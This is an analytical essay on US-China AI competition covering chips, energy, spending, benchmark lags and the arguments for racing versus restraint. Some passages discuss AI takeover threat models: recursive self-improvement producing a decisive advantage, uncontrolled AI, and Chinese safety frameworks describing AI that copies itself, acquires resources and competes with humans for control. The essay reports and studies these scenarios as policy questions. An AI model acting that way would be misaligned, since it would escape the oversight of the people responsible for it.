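# Should US-China competition in AI be accelerated or restrained, and does a declining economy lose the lead?

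## What are the United States and China competing for in AI, and who leads?

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind. Both governments see AI as a source of economic growth and military strength. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them out of China.

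Some Americans want the country to develop AI faster so that China does not overtake it. Others want it to slow down, alone or together with China, because they doubt that anyone can yet make very powerful AI safe. The economy matters to both arguments. Slower growth is dangerous if a country in economic decline loses its lead in AI, but it may be worth accepting if it gives the world more time for safety work.

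People disagree about what the two countries are competing for. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a widespread belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage in chips, cloud computing and frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and so secure lasting power. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in testimony titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Companies in both countries also want the rest of the world to build on their models.

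### What it takes to build a frontier model

A model starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers run enormous amounts of text and code through it and repeatedly make small changes to the parameters until its predictions improve. They then train it further on tasks such as writing software, and run many copies of it for customers. Every stage uses computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres.

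Researchers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ or so it estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September. Epoch labels both figures speculative because neither is based on a number from the developer.

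Neither country makes the best chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China cannot buy those machines. Its chip designers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, depend on factories such as SMIC's, which have to print fine circuits in repeated passes on older equipment. Chan reports that this wastes many chips and raises the cost of the rest, and considers it China's main near-term bottleneck.

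Chips need electricity, and the largest data centres now draw around a gigawatt, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Both require investment years before they bring in revenue. The last input is people who know how to get more out of the same hardware. China is strong here, with Chinese researchers making up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

Skill can make up for a lack of compute up to a point. Chinese developers rely heavily on designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text, and on storing parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation is a real problem but cannot explain most of China's progress,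 because it improves a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish original work that American researchers recognise.

The main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also own vast data centres. In China, Moonshot makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, Zhipu AI makes GLM, and DeepSeek and Tencent have their own models. Most top American models are closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet, while many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

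### Compute, energy, money and use

The United States has far more compute than China. Chinese developers say their shortage of compute is a core limit on their ability to compete, and Rhodium Group concludes that American chip restrictions keep China's total AI computing power substantially below the American level. China is replacing the chips it cannot buy with its own. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. But individual Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's.

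China has the advantage in energy. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, about 80% of it solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines run below their rated power most of the time, but even if the new capacity averages only a fifth of its rating, one year's building adds about 108 gigawatts of average output. The International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, or an average of about 49 gigawatts. China's new supply must also serve the rest of a large economy, but electricity is much less likely to hold back data centres there than in the United States, where companies already complain of waiting for power.

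The United States has a wide lead in AI spending. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, has planned a little over $53 billion across three years, less than Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The four American companies' planned spending is about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average, though comparing four companies with one exaggerates the national gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

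Use in industry is harder to compare. China's government wants AI applications and devices to reach 70% "penetration" of the economy by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group calls vague and difficult to quantify. There is firmer evidence of Chinese strength in some areas. The robot maker Unitree built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and by April 2026 developers had downloaded more Chinese than American models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Qwen, a Chinese model. But American developers earn far more from their models.

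### How large is the American lead?

The United States leads in capability on every broad ranking from late 2026 considered here. The size of the lead depends on the unit.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the time lag between open-weight and closed models. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it, using a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models across years. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was about three months.

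That lag was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time that the model had been on sale since October 23, and counting from that day gives 52 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, when it drops. It also excludes whatever the companies have built and kept private, and the closed models that some Chinese companies sell.

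The size of a lead in benchmark points depends on which tests are chosen. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work into one score. In mid-October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced harder tests, most of them with questions or answers hidden from developers, and Kimi's score fell to 46, 12 points behind the leader. American companies then released stronger models. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than its predecessor, but still trailed Claude Fable 5.2. That puts Kimi at least 16 points behind the leader if its score has not changed. A day later, Artificial Analysis'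 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked a Google model third, so the top three were all American.

Hidden tests matter because developers can train on public ones, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice on an unfamiliar hard problem. Kimi's results are also uneven. It led all models on one of the nine tests in the new index, a test of work at a computer's command line, but scored only 34% on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

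Ordinary users see a smaller difference. No Chinese model made the overall top 20 for the week of November 16 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The highest-ranked Chinese model, the older Kimi K3, came 22nd with a rating of 1488, against the leader's 1527. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the leader's answer to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time. Votes depend on taste as well as the models' ability, and many questions are too easy to separate two good models.

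Even on a single index, the gap in months can be inconsistent with the gap in points. From January 2026 on, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. This is partly because the top score rises in jumps, while the lag in months counts back to the day an American model passed a given score, regardless of the margin. Progress may also have sped up. In the July 2026 newsletter post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the model was at least four and probably six months behind, fewer than before, and added that "the months are denser now". The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays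 the same.

The late 2026 evidence suggests that the United States leads by roughly three months in public releases and by longer on hard private tests. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months* reports that the US government's testing centre still put that model about eight months behind in April 2026. Kimi K3, which came later, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, according to Raschka's figures. They do not support the claim in Axios' July headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

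The US lead is widest in compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, with an estimated tenth or less of the training compute. Moonshot came nearly six months later and could build on methods that others had already shown to work. A country can therefore stay close in capability with far less compute, but the shortage still limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model it can put to work. The future size of the compute gap depends heavily on chip policy.

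### Four policies under two words

People who argue about "accelerating" or "restraining" AI often mean different things by the same word. The debate involves at least four policies, which affect two separate quantities: how far ahead the United States is and how fast the world's most capable AI improves.

| Policy, seen from the United States | Example | First effect on the US lead | First effect on the speed of the frontier |
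|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own AI | Faster permits for power plants and data centres | Grows | Faster |
| Slow its own AI | Pacing: a limit on how fast frontier models improve, without stopping work on them | Shrinks | Slower, until China draws level |
| Slow China's AI | Export controls on chips | Grows | Little change while US companies are ahead |
| Slow both by agreement | A common limit that each side can check | Stays about the same | Slower |

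These are only the first effects, and some of them fade or reverse. In Chan's assessment, export controls have slowed China in the near term, but they also pushed its government and companies into an all-out effort to make their own chips, which may leave China stronger later. Speeding up American AI also helps China a little, because Chinese developers learn from American models.

A person can hold positions from more than one row. Chan wants more power and more research computing at home, selective export controls, and common safety protocols with China. Such protocols involve cooperation without any slowing of AI development, so people can easily misclassify the proposal. A person who fears AI may also support export controls, hoping that a bigger lead would leave room to slow down at home.

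### What "decline" can mean

The term "declining economy" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean absolute decline, in which the economy shrinks, or relative decline, in which it grows more slowly than a rival economy. If one economy grows at 2% a year and its rival at 5%, the first is in relative decline, but after ten years it is 22% larger and its rival is 63% larger. A country in relative decline can buy more chips every year while its share of the world's chips falls. A country whose economy is shrinking may have to buy fewer chips unless it takes money from other spending.

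Commentators have described both countries as declining. They usually cite the United States' falling share of world output during China's decades-long rise, and China's shrinking population, property slump and growth well below the pace of the 2000s. Slower growth is not an absolute or relative decline as long as the economy keeps growing and keeps up with its rival. Whether China is keeping up depends on the measure. Between 2021 and 2024, its economy grew faster than the US economy after inflation, but shrank relative to it when both were converted into dollars at market exchange rates.

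These findings lead to three disputes. The first is over how fast to develop AI. By Raschka's count, the successors to today's best Chinese open-weight model would catch up during an American pause of about three months if they kept improving at the same pace, though the private tests suggest it would take longer. The second is over whether economic strength decides who leads, since China has stayed within months of the frontier on a small fraction of the American budget. The third is over which of the two governments could make its own companies obey a limit on AI. Without that, a limit would not work, whether one country adopted it alone or both agreed to it.

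## Why do some want the United States to go faster?

President Donald Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and oppose slowing down. They and others have made four main arguments. The first country to build very powerful AI may gain an advantage that its rival cannot undo. The leading country's political values will shape how the world uses AI, so a democracy should lead. A large lead gives that country time to work on safety. Finally, a country's domestic rules slow its own AI development but not its rival's.

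### From an essay to government policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first three arguments in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner thought that China could still develop it first by stealing American methods and building power plants and data centres faster. He therefore wanted American AI companies to tighten their security greatly as well as move fast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's look back at the essay, finds its forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response that Aschenbrenner had expected.

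The Trump administration made winning the race official policy in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan. Their introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. It also recommends research into how AI models work and how to control them.

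The White House AI Action Plan's case for going faster was mostly about markets, standards and military strength, while Aschenbrenner's was about superintelligence. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Sacks as saying the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power.

Officials used stronger language in 2026. Bessent said in June that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

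Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Both men accepted that AI needs some guardrails, but neither gave details. Trump then called the companies' warnings "a hoax", Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). In November Bessent described a dialogue with China that covered model testing and serious incidents but included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

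The officials rarely explain what winning would mean. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" makes sense only if the loser could never recover. That is plausible mainly if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, soon needs no human work. The other arguments depend less on this happening.

| Argument | Made by | What has to be true | Does it need full recursive self-improvement soon? |
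|---|---|---|---|
| The first country there gains a lasting advantage | Aschenbrenner, Bessent | The leader can turn its lead into power before the follower catches up | Yes for military dominance, no for markets and standards |
| A democracy should lead | Aschenbrenner, the Action Plan | The leader influences how other people use AI | Only for the fear of a permanent dictatorship |
| A lead buys time for safety | Aschenbrenner | The lead is long enough and the leader chooses to spend it | No, but the time would matter most then |
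| Rules slow only the side that obeys | Johnson | Rules cost a lot of time and China avoids similar costs | No |

### Would the first country keep its advantage?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the strong form of this argument the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI takes over most or all AI research, progress speeds up because it no longer depends on human researchers, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and produce them in huge numbers, until it can disable a rival's forces while suffering little harm itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this position a "decisive strategic advantage". The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, since otherwise the leader would only be the first to lose control.

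Aschenbrenner illustrates the military step with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each year brought ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War.

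By the same arithmetic, the American lead of roughly three months in late 2026 would amount to only two and a half years of ordinary military progress, which would probably not be enough to overwhelm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner also describes a faster scenario, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months. In that case, a three-month lead might be enough. So with today's lead, the argument holds only if recursive self-improvement is both near and very fast.

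A lead also might not get longer once AI does the research. Suppose American AI doubles in ability at regular intervals and Chinese AI follows the same path three months later. The gap stays at three months, but the difference in ability is larger when progress is faster. A three-month lead makes the leader's AI about 19% more capable if ability doubles once a year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

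For the gap in months to grow too, the leader has to improve faster than the follower does when it reaches the same stage. The American advantage in compute could allow this. China has made up for its shortage of chips partly with skilled researchers, but if AI does the research, how many "researchers" a country has will depend largely on how many chips it has. This seems to me the best reason to expect that the next few years could differ from the last few.

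A country also needs time to turn better AI into military force, because factories have to build the drones and missile interceptors. A rival that sees them being built can react. A lead is worth less if it provokes an attack, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because the country that is behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres.

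So far, followers have caught up quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In December 2026, Moonshot's best model was about three months behind Anthropic's. The prediction could still come true in later cycles, but there is little sign of it yet.

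In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses Stanford University data to make the same point. On Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and nearly 12 times as much private AI investment in 2024. Abiri argues that the lead shrank because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years, many developers published their models, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

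The gap has not closed since then. In the Arena ratings for November 2026, the top model is about 2.6% ahead of the best Chinese one. American companies have kept reaching each level some months before Chinese companies. This is evidence against a lead that grows by itself, but humans still directed AI research in those years, and the pattern might change once they no longer do.

Faster American progress also helps China if Chinese companies can copy it. According to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that these companies distill closed American models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If that is right, spending on security would help the American lead more than spending on speed.

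The economic argument does not depend on superintelligence. A country whose companies sell the most AI earns more, and other countries may build their systems around its products. This is a good reason to want American companies to do well, but a rival can win back the advantage. The advantage also depends on which models people use, and Chinese models are already popular with developers who want to run models themselves.

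### Does it matter whose values lead?

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a rebellion. A ruler with an army of perfectly obedient machines would not have that problem. Aschenbrenner does not know which values are right, so he favours democracies because they allow competition and can correct their mistakes, not simply because "our values are better".

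Some AI companies have used similar language. Amadori and colleagues cite an essay in which Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that it wanted American-led AI to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI".

But the danger Aschenbrenner describes comes from concentrated power, and an elected leader could also abuse an obedient army of machines. He admits anyone would find the temptation hard to resist, and hopes the American constitutional tradition would hold. His argument therefore supports a democracy's lead only if courts, legislatures and elections can still restrain the people who control the AI. Garekar reports Trump's claim that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which would leave that restraint to one person.

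A more ordinary version of the concern applies to the models people use now. Chinese rules require AI services to respect "core socialist values", and the Action Plan tells a government testing centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. If millions of people get their information from a model, its treatment of political questions matters even if the model is far from superintelligent.

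For this purpose, though, being ahead at the frontier is less useful than being widely used. A company that wants a free model it can run on its own computers may not choose a closed American one just because it is three months ahead. Bessent drew this conclusion when he told Congress that the country needs more open models. "American values" can also change with the government. The Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, and a later administration could put them back.

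### Could a lead buy time for safety?

The third argument is that going faster now would give the United States time to make AI safe later. Aschenbrenner thinks that the country may have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. It could use part of a two-year lead for this, but with a two-month lead, he writes, there would be "no margin at all for safety". He considers an early treaty with China "fanciful", since either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. He would rather offer China a deal once the United States has clearly won.

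Trump has made a looser version of the argument. He said in September 2026 that winning would help address the risks of AI, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

By Aschenbrenner's own numbers, the United States does not have the lead it needs. A three-month lead is much closer to his two-month case than to his two-year one, and a six-month pause would last twice as long as the lead. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, which was also well short of two years. To reach two years, the United States would have to make its lead about eight times longer, and it has not done that so far despite spending far more than China. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore needs a way to slow China or stop it from copying, such as export controls or better security.

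The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down for safety, and there are only small examples of that. OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when it was ahead of its competitors. The US government held back two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Both were delays to finished models, and neither shows a country pausing the development of better ones because its lead gave it time.

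The events of September 2026 are a more direct test. The heads of leading American companies asked for a slowdown while the United States was ahead, which is when Aschenbrenner's strategy would allow one, but Trump and Johnson treated the lead as something to protect. This may always be tempting, because a lead looks valuable while it lasts and nobody can be sure the critical moment has come. A government that wants to use its lead for safety would probably have to decide in advance what would trigger a pause.

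Aschenbrenner's historical model is nuclear weapons. He says the United States used its leadership to create a system that limited their spread, but the timing does not fit this account well. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its 1946 proposal for international control failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other. Neither had won their rivalry, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

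Trying to extend a lead may also shrink it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that calling AI a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. If China responds to American talk of dominance by investing more, the United States has to move faster to keep the same lead. It is hard to know how much China's behaviour depends on American policy, and some of its investment would happen anyway.

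### Does regulation slow only the side that obeys it?

Johnson's warning about losing the race is an old one in Washington. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. That May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Amodei himself told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

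A rule's effect on the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. If every new American model had to wait two weeks for testing, a 93-day lead would fall to 79 days, but it would not keep falling, because companies could work on the next model in the meantime. A rule that made American research 10% slower would take away more than a month of progress every year, and if China kept up its own pace, the lead would be gone in about two and a half years. Johnson's argument is therefore much stronger against a moratorium than against a short safety test.

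The United States would not be the only country to regulate AI developers, because China already regulates its own. Abiri notes that China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept the requirements for security assessments and for registering algorithms with the government. These rules are mainly about political control, and they may slow companies less than American safety rules would.

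David Sacks's response to the companies is hard to reconcile with the race argument. He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei wanted rules to protect Anthropic from newer rivals, but said that companies afraid of their own models should go ahead and slow down. If the leading American companies did so, China would gain as much time as if Congress had ordered it. Sacks objects to government rules, and his objection would apply even if China had no AI industry.

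Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules substantially slow development, and the security gained from being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast without safeguards. Abiri rejects all three claims.

Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and gives environmental standards for cars as an example. That evidence is weaker than the evidence on how quickly followers catch up. Much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, whose costs and benefits appear over years. A delay too small to matter to a car company could matter in AI, where the contest is measured in months.

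The paper's third claim, which gives it its title, is that if each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up with powerful AI and little protection from it. Abiri expects cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Being first gives little protection against these dangers, because a terrorist can misuse an American model as well as a Chinese one. And if China catches up a few months later, the United States has given up its safeguards for a brief advantage.

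Abiri accepts that the bargain might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, as supporters of the dominance doctrine expect. Someone who thinks full recursive self-improvement is close can therefore agree that leads have been short and still want to race. But that person also has the most to fear from losing control of AI, which is a strong reason to keep the safeguards.

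Abiri's criticism applies to removing safeguards, which much of the Action Plan does not require. The government can approve power plants and data centres faster while still requiring companies to test their models before release. The administration has chosen not to require testing. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

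## Is China in the same race?

The strongest arguments for faster American AI development are about superintelligence, so they depend heavily on whether China is trying to build it too. American officials usually assume it is, but China's government, competing companies and researchers do not all want the same thing.

### What the government plans

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set out a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The plan remains the clearest official statement of China's ambition, but it came five years before ChatGPT, and a country could lead the world in AI without building superintelligence.

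China's more recent plans are mostly about putting AI to use. "AI Plus", the main national policy since 2025, aims to spread AI through industry and public services, chiefly to raise economic growth and cope with an ageing population. According to Transformer, the policy never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries grew rich from those technologies over decades, as businesses learned to use them, and having them a few months early made little difference.

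China has a lot of industry where it can use AI. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) reports that China employs about 105 million manufacturing workers, against 13 million in the United States, and runs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. Klaassen and McDonald conclude that China may be years ahead in deploying AI, but a welding robot or an automated crane can work without anything like a frontier model. Their figures are better evidence that China is good at automation and that its officials expect AI to be useful in the same places.

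The government's tolerance of open-weight models also fits this aim. Free models spread quickly through an economy, but foreign rivals can study them. If the government expected whoever built superintelligence first to win the competition, it would have little reason to let Moonshot publish its best work.

The spending is harder to interpret. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. Amadori and colleagues also cite a promise by the state-controlled Bank of China to put 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, into the AI industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest American companies planned to spend in 2026. Chips can train frontier models or run hospital software, so the spending doesn't show which of the two the government cares about more.

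Transformer's best evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI is that Beijing has not pooled the country's scarce chips for one large project. This makes a secret Chinese Manhattan Project unlikely. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies are not racing, because American companies are advancing the frontier even though Washington has not pooled chips either.

### What the companies want

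The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, as has Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

Chinese developers are also working on recursive self-improvement, and the case for a lasting first-mover advantage rests mostly on that step. In June, Chow (2026) described them in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. In September, The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) covered a paper in which 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement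 "a very plain idea".

Chinese AI companies have much less money than their ambitions require. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors, including its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever more compute would make no sense for companies with so few chips and so little capital. But that reasoning depends on their limited resources, so some of these companies might make the bet if the United States sold China many more advanced chips.

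Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that the American route leads to AGI. Zhu Songchun runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both think that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If they are right, building robots is a step towards AGI, so China's enthusiasm for robots does not prove that it has a different goal.

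The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to reach roughly human level but do not plan around AI far beyond it. Wu is an obvious exception. If this is broadly right, it would explain why Chinese companies can work towards AGI without talking about world dominance, since a lead of a few months matters much less if AI does not advance far beyond human level soon afterwards.

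### Are officials changing their minds?

Chinese leaders have given AI more attention since 2025. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should "secure a competitive edge in AI" (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*). Writing in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, called AI development a strategic question for the country (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) described Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy.

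Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect the "injustice" in Xi's speech with a long-standing Chinese story about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. This could be a reason to race even for leaders who never think about superintelligence, because a government that blames a century of weakness on missing the Industrial Revolution will not want to be far behind in AI.

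Official documents have also become more explicit about AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this change in two safety frameworks published under China's internet regulator. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the regulator asked developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

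In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with the scientist Zeng Yi, headed "Better slow than sorry". On November 16, *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has its own goals and threatens human survival. According to the LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expressed the journal's own view rather than a new policy.

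Most of this language is about danger. It shows that parts of the Chinese state now think very powerful AI is possible, which could lead them either to try to build it first or to be careful. So far they have mainly written safety documents. But Leopold Aschenbrenner and others expect China to "wake up" to AGI, and they can reasonably reply that this would begin with officials taking the idea seriously.

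Other officials worry about more immediate risks. In an essay published on September 13, 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. If American models can break into Chinese power grids, China has good reason to want equally capable models for defence. This motive alone could keep China close to the frontier, even if it has no plan to build superintelligence.

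### Who built the race narrative?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion and largely accept it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict.

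A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little in China's public plans or behaviour that looks like an attempt to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it. In this view, the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Many people who describe it as a national contest gain from doing so, through government contracts, lighter regulation or the value of their investments.

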